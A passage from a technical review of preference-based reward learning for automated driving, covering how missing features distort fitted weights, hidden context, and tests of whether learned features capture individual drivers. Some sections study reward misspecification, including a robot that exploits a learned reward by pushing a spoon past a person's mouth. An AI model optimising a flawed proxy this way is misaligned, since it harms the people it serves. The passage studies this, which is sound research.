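Such adjustments can be large, judging by the weights that Sun and colleagues report. They set the weight on reaching the target lane to 1 and measured the others relative to it. In the model without courtesy, the weight was 20,800 on keeping to the speed limit and 580 on avoiding jerk. With courtesy included, the speed weight fell to 196 and the jerk weight rose to 67,000. An engineer might conclude from the first model that the drivers cared mainly about speed, and from the second that they cared far more about smoothness. The data may have constrained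 these weights poorly, in which case neither conclusion is safe.

The result is evidence both for and against fixed features. An engineer noticed a gap, wrote a formula for it and improved the predictions, but the original list had looked complete while missing something important. Both models used one set of weights for all the drivers, so the experiment doesn't show whether some were more courteous than others. Sun and colleagues also suggest that designers might want cars to be more courteous than people are.

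### Shared weights tested on new people

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* provides the strongest evidence that a hand-written list of features can carry over to new people. Ten pairs of people drove small vehicles side by side through office corridors while holding a conversation, for 409 minutes in total. The researchers refitted the shared weights ten times, each time leaving out one pair and testing on that pair's choices.

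On a scale where 1 is the best rank and 0.5 is chance, the motion closest to what the drivers did ranked 0.898 on average, with a range of 0.848 to 0.934 across the pairs. The log-likelihood for pairs left out of the fitting was only 0.014 lower than with weights fitted to everyone, so the model fit new people almost as well.

A rank of 0.898 is good but not precise. The log-likelihood for chance implies roughly 118 possible motions, so about a dozen typically scored higher than the driver's own. A ranking this accurate may rule out unsuitable driving without identifying what a particular person would do.

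The features avoid one weakness of the simulator's speed formula. Most of them measure the distance from a preferred value, and the researchers took many of those values from the recordings instead of fixing them in advance. For example, the preferred speed changes with the curve of the path, while the weights stay the same. But the drivers' speeds clustered at 1.24 m/s, the limit set by the vehicles' governor, so the data cannot show which drivers would have liked to go faster.

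The preferred separation has a different problem, because the model allows only one and the drivers used two. They alternated between riding close together on a diagonal and riding further apart, level with each other. The sideways distance between them was typically 0.65 m in the first formation and 1.41 m in the second. In simulation, the model's vehicles settled in between, at about 1.16 m. Changing the weights can't correct this, because the formula has only one peak. The omission has little to do with individual style, though, because all ten pairs used both formations, and each spent between 38% and 60% of the time in the close one.

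Ranking new pairs well is also weak evidence that the weights work for driving over time. The researchers changed several weights before running the planner, because fitting to single moments cannot reveal problems that build up, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

They did not fit weights to each pair, so nobody knows whether personal weights would have predicted the choices better. The rank may have varied between pairs because their preferences differed or because some pairs drove less predictably. Each pair drove for 32 to 51 minutes in several sessions, so researchers could help separate these explanations by fitting a pair's weights to some sessions and testing them on the others. If personal weights did no better than shared ones, either the pairs wanted much the same thing or the features did not capture how their preferences differed.

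## What a missing feature does to the learned preferences

If someone cares about an aspect of driving that is not on the feature list, that aspect still influences their answers, and fitting the model to those answers distorts their weights on the listed features. Two people with opposite preferences can then end up with the same weights, and one person can end up with different weights depending on which drives they compare. This can happen even when the model fits each person's answers as well as it can.

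### From the true preference to the fitted weight

Suppose a passenger compares drives on a motorway where cars overtake on the left. They care about speed, which the model measures, and about which lane the car uses, which it does not. For each query, let x be how much better drive A scores than drive B on speed, and let z be how much more time A spends in the left lane. (The letters x and v had other meanings in the previous section.) The true difference in reward is

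R(A) − R(B) = w·x + v·z

Here w is the passenger's weight on speed and v is their weight on the left lane. The weight v is positive for someone who likes the left lane and negative for someone who would rather keep right.

The model has no access to z, but x may reveal something about it. If the faster drive in a query usually overtakes, it also tends to spend more time in the left lane. So z splits into a part that x predicts and a remainder e:

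z = a·x + e

The slope a is how much z rises, on average, when x rises by 1. The remainder averages zero, and its standard deviation is s. Putting this into the first formula gives

R(A) − R(B) = (w + a·v)·x + v·e

The learned speed preference now includes part of the lane preference. The rest, v·e, varies from query to query and can't be predicted from x, so it acts as random error in the model.

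At best, the model matches how often the passenger picks A at each value of x. That frequency is the sigmoid averaged over all the values e might take. When e follows a normal distribution, no simple formula gives this average exactly, but it can be approximated well because the sigmoid has almost the same shape as a cumulative normal curve with a variance of 8/π, or about 2.55. According to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021), the two curves never differ by more than 0.02.

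Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed shifts produces another such curve, and its variance is the sum of the two. Here the variance grows from 8/π to 8/π + v²s², which makes the curve flatter. Turning the flatter curve back into a sigmoid, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) does in its derivation, gives

fitted weight ≈ (w + a·v) / √(1 + π·v²·s²/8)

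The weight on speed absorbs whatever part of the lane preference is correlated with speed (top line), and the part that speed does not predict shrinks that weight towards zero (bottom line).

Econometricians worked out this effect decades ago for models of yes-or-no choices, which use the same sigmoid. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) credits Yatchew and Griliches (1985) with the first straightforward derivation of the shrinkage, and notes that Lee had mentioned it in passing in 1982. The econometric version uses the sigmoid's own variance, 3.29, in place of 8/π.

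In *Logistic Regression*, Mood tested that older version on 1,000 artificial data sets of 10,000 choices each. The measured variable had a true weight of 1, and the omitted variable had a standard deviation of 1 and was unrelated to the measured one.

| Weight on the omitted variable | Fitted weight in Mood's simulations | Formula with 8/π | Formula with 3.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
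| 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The version with 8/π is closer in every row. It assumes that the remainder is roughly normal, but some aspects of driving are not, such as whether the car merges in front of another or behind it. Cramer (2006) simulated both cases in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*. Omitting a normally distributed variable reduced a weight of 1 to 0.66, and omitting one with two equally likely values and the same variance reduced it to 0.61. The formula gives 0.66 for both, so it is a fair guide even when the remainder is not normal.

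### Opposite tastes with the same weight

In this example, three passengers care equally about speed (w = 1) and differ only in how they feel about the left lane. The table gives the weight on speed that the model would learn for each passenger when s = 1.

| Passenger | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the left lane (v = 2) | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Does not mind (v = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
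| Likes to keep right (v = −2) | 0.62 | 0 | 1.25 |

When speed and lane are unrelated in the queries (a = 0), the passengers with opposite tastes get the same weight, because the formula then contains v only as a square and the direction of the taste has no effect.

The model gets two queries wrong in which drive A is better on speed by 1. In the first, A also spends more time in the left lane, by 1, and in the second it spends less, by 1. The passenger who likes the left lane picks A 95% of the time in the first query and 27% in the second. For the passenger who likes to keep right, the percentages are reversed. The model predicts 65% for both passengers in both queries. It represents two people with strong and opposite preferences as the same slightly inconsistent person, which may be one reason Katz and colleagues found that the rewards they learned for different users looked alike.

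A model with a missing feature can still predict well on average. In one of Cramer's simulated samples of 3,000 choices, omitting a variable cut the weight on the remaining one from 0.96 to 0.67, but the remaining variable's average effect on the probability of a choice hardly changed, from 0.12 to 0.13. Predictions of individual choices got worse. The reported log-likelihoods imply that the typical probability the model gave to the actual choice fell from 67% to 56%.

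If a missing feature is unrelated to all the listed features, leaving it out shrinks their weights by the same factor. Cramer points out that the weights keep their relative sizes, so a planner would still make the right trade-offs between the measured features. But the car would ignore the missing feature, in this case the lane. In a model with a rationality coefficient, that coefficient would shrink instead, as if the passenger were answering carelessly.

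Comparing the sizes of different people's weights is riskier. Mood warns against comparing such coefficients across groups, because the amount of unexplained variation may differ between them. Likewise, a driver with a weight of 0.62 on speed may care less about speed than a driver with a weight of 1, or may care just as much but also have a favourite lane, which the features leave out.

### How the choice of queries changes the weight

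The other columns of the table describe the same three people answering different queries. If the faster drive tends to use the left lane (a = 0.5), the passenger who likes that lane appears to care a great deal about speed, and the one who likes to keep right appears not to care at all. If the faster drive tends to keep right, these results are reversed. An engineer who saw only one of these columns would think the two passengers value speed very differently, although they value it equally.

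A strong enough correlation can reverse a learned preference. At a = −1, the passenger who likes the left lane gets a weight of −0.62 on speed, as if they preferred the car to miss its target speed. A model that allows only weights of zero or more would set this weight to zero.

With several measured features, the errors also change the ratios between the weights, and these ratios determine how the car drives. Suppose the passenger who likes the left lane has a true weight of 1 on both speed and clearance. In the queries, time in the left lane rises with speed (slope 0.5) and falls with clearance (slope −0.25). The fitted weights are then 1.25 for speed and 0.31 for clearance, a ratio of about four to one, although the passenger values the two equally. Errors like these may be one reason the other weights changed so much when Sun and colleagues added courtesy to their model.

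The slope a is a property of the queries that nobody chooses deliberately. Active querying looks for pairs of drives with useful differences in the measured features, but those drives can also differ in unmeasured ones. When two drives differ sharply in speed, often one overtakes and the other doesn't. In the simulator that Katz and colleagues used, the other car always makes the same lane change, so the fast drives may well all pass it on the same side.

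Active querying also adapts to each person's answers. Two passengers with identical tastes may therefore face different sets of queries, with different slopes, and end up with different learned weights. The slope can also change during a session as the system moves from broad questions to finer ones. Random queries would avoid this adaptation, but the slope would still not be zero, because fast drives tend to overtake however the system selects them.

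*Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models* (Lee, 1980) shows that omitting a feature does not distort the remaining weights if the measured and omitted variables are unrelated among cases with the same answer. If they are instead unrelated across all cases, the weights still shrink. In the example, the passenger who likes the left lane would get the correct weight of 1 at a slope of about 0.3, because the part of the lane preference it absorbs would offset the shrinkage, but an engineer who does not know what is missing cannot arrange this.

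Weights fitted to someone's own driving have the same problem, because the slope then depends on which alternatives the model compares with each recorded drive. They can also be wrong if the learner is mistaken about which options the driver considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In simple simulated grids, it was usually harmless but in the worst cases led the learner towards the opposite of the true preference. A driver who stays behind a lorry because they have not noticed a gap in the next lane could appear to dislike overtaking. Comparison queries largely avoid this error, because the options are the two drives the system showed.

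### Why more answers do not correct the weight

As more questions of the same kind are answered, the estimate approaches the weight given by the formula, which may be wrong. In Mood's simulations with an omitted weight of 2, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.03 and averaged 0.61, about 13 standard deviations below the true value of 1. A system that tracks a probability distribution over the weights would likewise become increasingly certain of a wrong value.

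A 2026 theorem separates these two kinds of error. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that cannot observe the full situation and computes its features from an estimate of the hidden part. For driving, the hidden part might be whether another driver intends to give way. They prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward that contains one term for the limited number of comparisons and another for the inaccurate features. The first term vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but the second remains until the estimate of the hidden part improves. (A third term comes from a device that keeps the calculation stable.)

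The bound requires that errors in the estimate do not build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci ensure this with a condition on how quickly the influence of past states fades. The bound covers features that the learner measures inaccurately. A missing feature is worse, because the learner has no estimate of it to improve.

### Hidden context

A person's answers can depend on more than the drive itself. For example, a passenger may want a gentle ride when tired and a brisk one when late. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model. Their examples include the day of the week, the identity of the person answering and the criterion that person was applying. An unmeasured aspect of a drive also fits the definition.

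A model that can give each option any score is more flexible than a weighted sum. With unlimited data and queries that pair options at random, such a model provably ranks the options by the average share of comparisons each would win against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

A missing feature can make the learned ranking depend on which options are in the queries. Suppose the model has no feature for tiredness. On 60% of trips the passenger is rested and prefers a brisk ride, then a moderate one, then a slow one. On the other 40% they are tired and prefer moderate, then slow, then brisk. If the queries offer only brisk and moderate rides, the brisk ride wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If the queries also include the slow ride, and compare each pair equally often, the brisk ride still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the moderate ride wins 70% because it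 always beats the slow one. The moderate ride then gets the highest score, even though the passenger's preferences haven't changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite hidden context, the model still ranks options by their average value to the person if the hidden influences are independent across options, equally variable for all of them, and meet a mild condition on their distribution. This resembles the a = 0 case above, where the weights shrink but keep their proportions.

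They also prove that no method can guarantee the right ranking in general, even with unlimited comparisons. An answer records which ride a person preferred on that trip, but not how strongly. In their analysis, the tired passenger's answers would be the same whether the brisk ride slightly annoyed them or made them sick. In models with a sigmoid, how consistently someone answers gives some information about strength, but only if the engineer can tell random error from hidden context.

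The size of the effect can be partly measured. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a model that gives each option a range of scores instead of one, then calculated how much of the total variation the observed inputs explained. In comparisons of chatbot replies, the explained share was 0.89 for data judged on helpfulness and 0.77 for data judged on harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels. For the passengers with opposite lane preferences, however, such a model would find the same spread, since v²s² is 4 for both. The spread could suggest that something is missing, but it would not show which lane each passenger prefers.

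### When the car optimises an incomplete reward

The reward function also has to guide the planner, and the drive that scores highest may look quite unlike the ones in the queries. Knox and colleagues note that leaving an attribute out of a reward function amounts to being indifferent to it. If the reward counts progress but not the passenger's experience, the car may accelerate hard and jerkily, because discomfort doesn't lower the reward.

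Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how severe the effect of omissions can be in an abstract model. A person values several attributes and always prefers more of each, but a constraint limits how much of them is achievable together. At that limit, gaining more of one means giving up some of another. A machine maximizes a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine could trade any remaining amount for a little more of an attribute in the objective.

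A small example based on their constraint shows why the problem is easy to miss. Suppose a passenger values progress and comfort equally, so the value of a ride is their sum, and the car can reach any combination for which progress² + comfort² is at most 100. The car starts with progress of 2.8 and comfort of 9.6, for a total of 12.4, and then maximises progress alone. The total rises to 14.1, when progress and comfort are both about 7.1, and then falls to 10, when progress is 10 and comfort is zero. An engineer who tested the car while the total was rising would conclude that optimising progress was working.

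Their main theorem is stronger. It states that the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes. This needs two conditions:

- Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of achievable states with at least a given utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every level of utility.
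- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

The compactness condition holds, for example, when utility and the constraint function are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to what it adds to the constraint function, and the latter amount never drops below some positive minimum. A weighted sum gives every unit of a feature the same utility, so each further unit would have to add more and more to the constraint function.

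Driving meets these conditions only in part. Brakes and tyres limit how rough a ride can get, so the loss is bounded. The theorem also assumes an objective that can always go higher, whereas the simulator's speed and lane features have a maximum. Once the car is in the centre of a lane at the speed that maximises the speed feature, sacrificing comfort can't improve either feature, although protecting comfort earns no reward either. The weaker result, that a planner will sacrifice an omitted attribute whenever doing so increases its reward, is more relevant to an engineer.

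Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the machine holds all the omitted attributes at their starting values, provided the objective scores the included attributes correctly at those values. They acknowledge that this is hard for attributes nobody has listed. They also show that, under some assumptions about how the machine uses resources, small improvements in the objective benefit the person if it contains the attributes that person cares about most in the current state, relative to the resources those attributes require. This suggests a way to choose a short list of attributes, though the list needs revising as the state changes.

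Their machine receives a reward that is correct for the features it includes. A learned reward can be worse because its weights have absorbed part of the missing feature's effect. Suppose smoothness is the unmeasured feature, and the queries come from recorded human driving in which people who hold a steady speed also tend to drive smoothly. With the numbers from the example (v = 2 and a = 0.5), the weight on speed rises to 1.25, while weights on features unrelated to smoothness shrink to 62% of their true size, so speed counts twice as much as it should relative to those features. But the planner can hold its target speed for longer by accelerating hard to reach it, a combination that was rare in the recordings. The passenger's preference for smooth driving can therefore make the ride rougher by increasing the weight on speed.

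Published driving rewards can go wrong outside normal driving. Knox and colleagues compared two extreme cases, a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash the higher score. Engineers had designed these rewards by hand, so the result is a reason for caution when optimising driving rewards, but it doesn't measure what a missing feature does to learned weights.

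### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested whether held-out accuracy, the share of answers kept out of training that the model predicts correctly, reveals such problems in three simulated robot tasks. Tien, He and colleagues trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, using answers generated from a known true reward. They then let a robot optimise the learned reward. In this first experiment, the model could observe everything that mattered.

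| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the robot's poor behaviour higher than the behaviour learned from the true reward, so the problem was the reward, not the search for a good policy. In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for moving the spoon further in that direction predicted the answers about as well as a reward for getting close to the mouth. The robot optimised the learned reward by pushing the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

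This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that correlates with what people care about instead of the thing itself. A driving model could make the same mistake. If every car in the queries stayed below the passenger's ideal speed, "faster is better" and "closer to the ideal speed is better" would predict the same answers. But the two rules would lead to very different drives once the planner could exceed that speed.

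Tien and colleagues then hid the information about the food from the model that learned the feeding reward. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. It still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that optimised the true reward without this information succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was not needed to feed someone properly. Leaving it out had damaged the learned reward, which put too much weight on one part of the distance to the mouth and some weight on a joint angle and two arm movements that had no bearing on the true reward. The top line of the formula describes the same kind of error, in which the influence of a missing feature is attributed to the available ones.

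Adding every measurement an engineer can think of can also make the results worse. In the reaching task, the robot's behaviour got steadily worse as the researchers added irrelevant measurements. Fast joint movements happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the examples, so the robot folded its arm and spun. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, a paper from transport research, concludes that superfluous variables do not prevent a choice model from reaching the correct coefficients with enough data, while excluded ones can change them. That conclusion assumes that the model has the right form and enough varied data, and it does not cover how small errors in the coefficients affect a planner.

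Better accuracy did not reliably mean better behaviour. In the tests with simulated human error, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy behaved worse than others with less training data and 98.5% accuracy. These experiments used flexible networks and artificial answers, and none involved driving. A weighted sum of four hand-coded features has far fewer ways to go wrong, but it can still fail for the same reason. Held-out queries from the same source share the slope a that distorted the weights, while the planner's own drives may not share it. Engineers can test for this by asking passengers to compare the drive the planner chooses with lower-scoring alternatives.

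## Testing whether the features tell drivers apart

A car can drive sensibly with hand-coded features and still give every passenger the same ride. To test for this, researchers fit a separate set of feature weights for each of several people and compare the resulting rewards. If the rewards differ, and the differences predict what each person chooses, the features capture something individual. Similar rewards are harder to interpret, because the features may have missed real differences or the people may have wanted the same thing.

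Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) learned people's rewards from comparison queries. Katz and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding a learned feature to four hand-coded ones would reveal differences that the four had missed.

### Similar rewards from hand-coded features

Sadigh and colleagues' method calculates how much of the sample of possible weight vectors each answer to a candidate query would rule out. The query's score is the smaller of the two amounts, so a high-scoring query is useful whichever drive the person picks.

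An answer rarely rules out a weight vector completely. In Bıyık and Sadigh's version, a vector that agrees with the answer keeps its full probability, while one that disagrees by a reward difference of d keeps a fraction exp(−d) of it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 vectors give drive A a reward 2 higher than drive B, and the other 400 do the reverse. Answer A would leave 600 + 400 × exp(−2), or about 654, removing 35% of the total. Answer B would leave about 481, removing 52%. The query's score is the smaller of these percentages, 35%. A query that split the vectors evenly, with the same reward difference, would score 43%, so the system would ask it first.

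Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on how fast their method narrows the estimate. With three times as many queries as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 95% as much volume from the distribution over weights. The proof assumes that people answer according to the choice model and the given features, so it doesn't show whether any weights on those features describe the person.

They then tried the method on real people. According to Katz and colleagues, the rewards learned for different people came out similar.

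Bıyık and Sadigh got the same result a year later with a faster version. In their driving task, the original search took 79 seconds per query, so 150 queries would have meant more than three hours of waiting. Their version chooses ten queries at a time and took 5.5 seconds per query. It starts with the 200 most informative pairs of drives in a large pool, finds the two most similar pairs, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten pairs are left.

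The method considers two comparisons "alike" if they have similar differences on the measured features. Two comparisons can match on all four features but differ in, for example, which lane the car uses. The method tends to drop one of them as a near duplicate, even though a driver who answered them differently would reveal a preference that the features miss.

Ten people answered 150 of these queries about driving. Their weights were very similar. Bıyık and Sadigh thought this was because the task mainly models natural driving, and they called the result consistent with the one from 2017.

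Two of the ten stood out. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that these weights could correspond to a more aggressive style. But the second person may have differed mainly in how they read the animation, since the collision feature changes smoothly with distance and has no boundary between a near miss and a crash. The estimates for both were also less certain than those for the other eight. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) repeats these findings, apparently from the same experiment, so it adds no further drivers.

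In the same experiment, the participants answered another 150 queries about a simulated robot tossing a ball towards two baskets, again with four hand-coded features. This time their weights fell into four groups. For example, three people preferred the red basket, while others preferred the green one and disagreed about whether hitting the red basket was better than missing both. So the learning method can separate people with four fixed features when they want clearly different things and the features measure those things. The two main explanations for the similar driving weights are therefore that the participants wanted much the same driving, or that they differed in ways the features did not measure.

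### Other reasons for similar weights

Whether two people's weights count as similar depends on what they are compared with. Bıyık points out that legal driving takes up a very small part of the space of possible rewards. Most weight vectors would make a car crash or leave the road. Compared with those, any two licensed drivers' weights look almost the same.

Common measures of similarity can hide differences for the same reason. In their simulations, Bıyık and Sadigh compared learned and true weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. Suppose one driver has weights of 1 on lane keeping, 0.5 on speed, 1 on heading and 6 on avoiding collisions, and another has 0.5, 1, 1 and 6. The cosine is 0.99 because both drivers have the same large weight on avoiding collisions. But the first driver would give up two units of the speed feature for one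 unit of lane keeping, and the second only half a unit. An engineer studying individual style should compare these trade-offs directly and leave out the concerns that everyone shares.

In another driving study in Bıyık's thesis, people agreed closely on speed and avoiding collisions but varied widely in how much they cared about the lane centre and the distance to the edge of the road. This is evidence that weights on fixed, hand-coded features can sometimes tell drivers apart. It does not establish that the differences were stable, since people who care little about the lane centre may also answer questions about it less consistently.

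People with different weights can end up with the same drive. If one trajectory has the highest value on every feature, it has the highest reward for any weights of zero or more. On an empty road in the simulator, that trajectory is a straight drive along a lane centre at maximum speed. The weights affect the result only when the features conflict, such as when the other car blocks the way and the planner must slow down or change lanes. Even then, if there is an easy way round, the planner may choose it for everyone.

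A fixed set of weights can also average out real changes in one person's preferences. A passenger's preferences may shift as frustration with another driver builds up, and Basu, Bıyık and colleagues point out in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* that such shifts look like noise when the system learns from separate comparisons. Two drivers with quite different tempers could then get similar average weights. Even if their tastes never change, two people with opposite tastes on an unmeasured feature can get identical weights, as the left-lane example showed.

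### Adding one learned feature

Bıyık and Sadigh suggested learning the features themselves as future work, and Bıyık later did this in a study with Katz and colleagues. The researchers kept the four hand-coded features and added a fifth to the weighted sum. A small neural network, fitted separately to each person, computes the fifth feature, so both its formula and its weight can differ between people.

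The network has one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit adds up the inputs using its own weights, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network combines these 100 outputs into one number. In the study's code, which Katz, Maleki and colleagues published as *FeatureLearningPrefs*, a final function maps that number to between −1 and 1. With five inputs, the network has 701 adjustable numbers.

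Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen queries, plus 75 test queries that were the same for everyone. For each driver, the researchers trained the network on 70 of the 100 answers and checked it on the other 30. The network had ten times as many adjustable numbers as training answers, so it could easily memorise the answers without learning anything general, and the result depended on its random starting values. Katz and colleagues therefore trained it 40 times for each driver and kept the five best runs.

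The learned feature raised held-out accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except user 3. Katz and colleagues also computed the best trajectory under each driver's reward. These trajectories were nearly identical for everyone except user 13 when the reward used only the hand-coded features, but they varied from driver to driver once the learned feature was added. They concluded that the learned feature made the model more accurate and more expressive, with results specific to each user.

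This fits their hypothesis that the four features are adequate for reasonable driving but not for describing an individual. But the hypothesis combines three claims: the hand-coded model is incomplete, what it lacks differs between drivers, and the learned feature captures those differences. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the other two.

### How strong the gain in accuracy is

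The improvement across the group is unlikely to be luck. If the learned feature were as likely to reduce accuracy as to raise it, the chance of at least 14 of the 15 drivers improving would be about 1 in 2,000. That figure is only a rough guide, because the drivers all answered the same test queries and their results are not fully independent.

For a single driver, the evidence is often weak. If the gains are in percentage points, a 2% gain on 75 answers is one or two more correct answers, and a 21% gain is about 16. A driver's accuracy would rise by eight points, or six answers, if the learned feature corrected ten predictions and spoiled four. If each changed prediction were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. If the feature instead corrected 20 predictions and spoiled four, for a gain of 16 answers, a split at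 least that uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The largest gains are therefore convincing for individual drivers, but the smallest could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the best of many training runs by their scores on a set of answers inflates the chosen run's score on that set. If 40 independent models each had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest-scoring one would probably get around 95% on 30 answers. The separate set of 75 test answers is therefore essential for measuring the chosen model's accuracy.

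Every drive in the queries came from a reward built on the four hand-coded features, so the two drives in a query tended to differ in ways those features measure. The hand-coded model should therefore predict choices between them well. The learned feature helped even on these queries, which is a point in favour of Katz and colleagues. With more varied drives, such as recordings of people driving, the hand-coded model might have done worse and the gain from the learned feature might have been larger.

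However, the network also learned only from these drives. It had little or no evidence about drives that the four features could not produce under any weighting, such as one that holds a moderate speed on an open road or keeps to one side of its lane.

### A missing quantity or a wrong formula

The improvement is evidence that the hand-coded model left something out, but not necessarily that a quantity was missing. The network used the same kinds of quantities as the hand-coded features but could combine them freely, so it may mostly have corrected the formulas.

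Such a correction could be large for the passenger in the earlier example, who likes to travel at 80% of the maximum speed. The fitted model wrongly predicts that this passenger will pick 1.0 over 0.8, so if 15 of the 75 test queries offered that choice, it would get all 15 wrong. A network with speed as its only input could learn a peak at 0.8 and get them right. This would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, close to the largest gain in the study, without any new measurement.

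A network can also represent combinations that a weighted sum of separate features cannot. For example, a driver might not mind a high speed or a nearby car alone but dislike the two together. The hand-coded model includes both quantities but has no term for their combination.

The exception is a fifth input to the network, which had no counterpart among the hand-coded features. Any gain that depended on it would be evidence of a missing quantity. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fit three models to each driver:

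1. the four hand-coded features alone
2. the same features plus a network that receives only the quantities used in their formulas
3. the same features plus a network that also receives the fifth input.

The improvement from model 1 to model 2 would show how much the wrong formulas hurt performance, and any further improvement with model 3 would show how much the new quantity helps. An extra input also gives the network more room to fit chance patterns in the data, so a fair comparison would give model 2 a fifth input too, filled with the new quantity's values in shuffled order.

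Model 2 could use a Gaussian process instead of a network. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that learns a smooth function without a fixed formula and estimates the uncertainty at each point. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses this method. If the Gaussian process and the network agreed on the shape of a driver's preference, that shape would be less likely to be a quirk of the network.

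Even model 3 could not represent everything. If the network scores each snapshot separately and adds up the scores, it still cannot tell surging and braking from steady slowing, unless an input encodes the order of the snapshots. A small gain for one driver therefore does not prove that the hand-coded features suited that driver. The features may have described User 3 well, or User 3 may have answered inconsistently or cared about something that neither model could represent.

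The distinction between a wrong formula and a missing quantity matters less for Katz and colleagues' claim about hand-coded features, because both are equally faults of hand-coding. But an engineer needs to know which fault is present, because a wrong formula can be replaced with a better one, while a missing quantity may require a new sensor.

### Whether the learned feature is personal

Accuracy might have improved for all 14 drivers for the same reason. If the hand-coded speed formula is wrong for nearly everyone, 14 separate networks could each learn roughly the same correction. The learned features would then raise accuracy across the group without capturing anything about individual style.

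Katz and colleagues did not check whether one driver's learned feature predicts another driver's answers. Their design allows this check because all 15 drivers answered the same 75 test queries. Researchers could test each driver's fitted model on every driver's answers, which would give 225 accuracy scores, 15 of them for drivers' own models. They could then compare how well each driver's own model and the other 14 models predict that driver's answers. They would need to do this both with and without the learned feature.

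| With hand-coded features only | With the learned feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A driver's own model does no better than other drivers' models | A driver's own model does clearly better | The learned feature captures individual differences that the hand-coded features miss |
| A driver's own model does no better | A driver's own model still does no better, but all models improve | The hand-coded features have a fault that affects everyone |
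| A driver's own model does clearly better | A driver's own model leads by about the same margin, and all models improve | The weights already capture individual differences, and the learned feature corrects a shared fault |

The code published with the study may make this check easy. Its instructions load user 1's saved training answers, test answers and trained network from separate files. With the same files for the other 14 drivers, anyone could run the comparison without recruiting new participants.

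Another control would be to train a single network on all the drivers' answers, 1,050 instead of 70, and give each person their own weight on its output. If this shared feature predicted drivers' answers as well as the personal ones, the simplest conclusion would be that the original list lacked a feature everyone needs. If the personal networks did better despite each having a fifteenth of the data, that would be strong evidence of individual differences.

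Both checks depend on how much the drivers disagree. If two drivers give the same answer to 90% of the queries, even perfect models of them differ on only 10%, which is seven or eight answers out of 75. So researchers should first count how often each pair of drivers disagreed, which requires no model.

Anyone comparing drivers also needs to know how often a driver answers the same query differently. If a driver picks the drive they prefer in 90% of queries, and their mistakes are independent, they will give the same answer to a repeated query with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If two drivers also agreed with each other 82% of the time, mistakes alone could explain their disagreements, and similar rewards would be the right result. If they agreed only 60% of the time, they would clearly have different tastes, and a model that gave them the same reward would be missing that difference.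 Repeating a few of the test queries would give a rough estimate of each driver's consistency.

### Whether the different drives reflect different drivers

The varied trajectories are the study's most striking result, but they may not reflect individual driving styles, even though they look like them. A flexible reward produces varied trajectories more easily than a rigid one, whether or not the people differ. Two networks can give the same answers to nearly all the queries and still score drives outside those queries very differently. The planner may then choose a drive that the networks had no evidence about, as happened with the robot that pushed a spoon past a person's mouth.

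Katz and colleagues did not report how much the trajectories vary between training runs for the same driver. They kept five runs for each person, so researchers could compute the best trajectory for each run and compare the distances between them. If the trajectories from one driver's five runs differed as much as those from five different drivers, the variation would come from the training rather than the people.

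Agreement between runs would still not be enough, because all five learned from the same answers and could share the same accidental patterns. A stricter test would be to split each driver's answers into two halves, fit a separate model to each half, and check whether the two resulting trajectories are closer to each other than to those of other drivers. With 15 drivers, random matching would correctly pair the halves for about one driver on average, and for four or more less than 2% of the time. However, each half would contain only 50 answers, so the test could fail for lack of data even if the drivers had distinct styles. Collecting the halves on different days would also show whether the style lasts.

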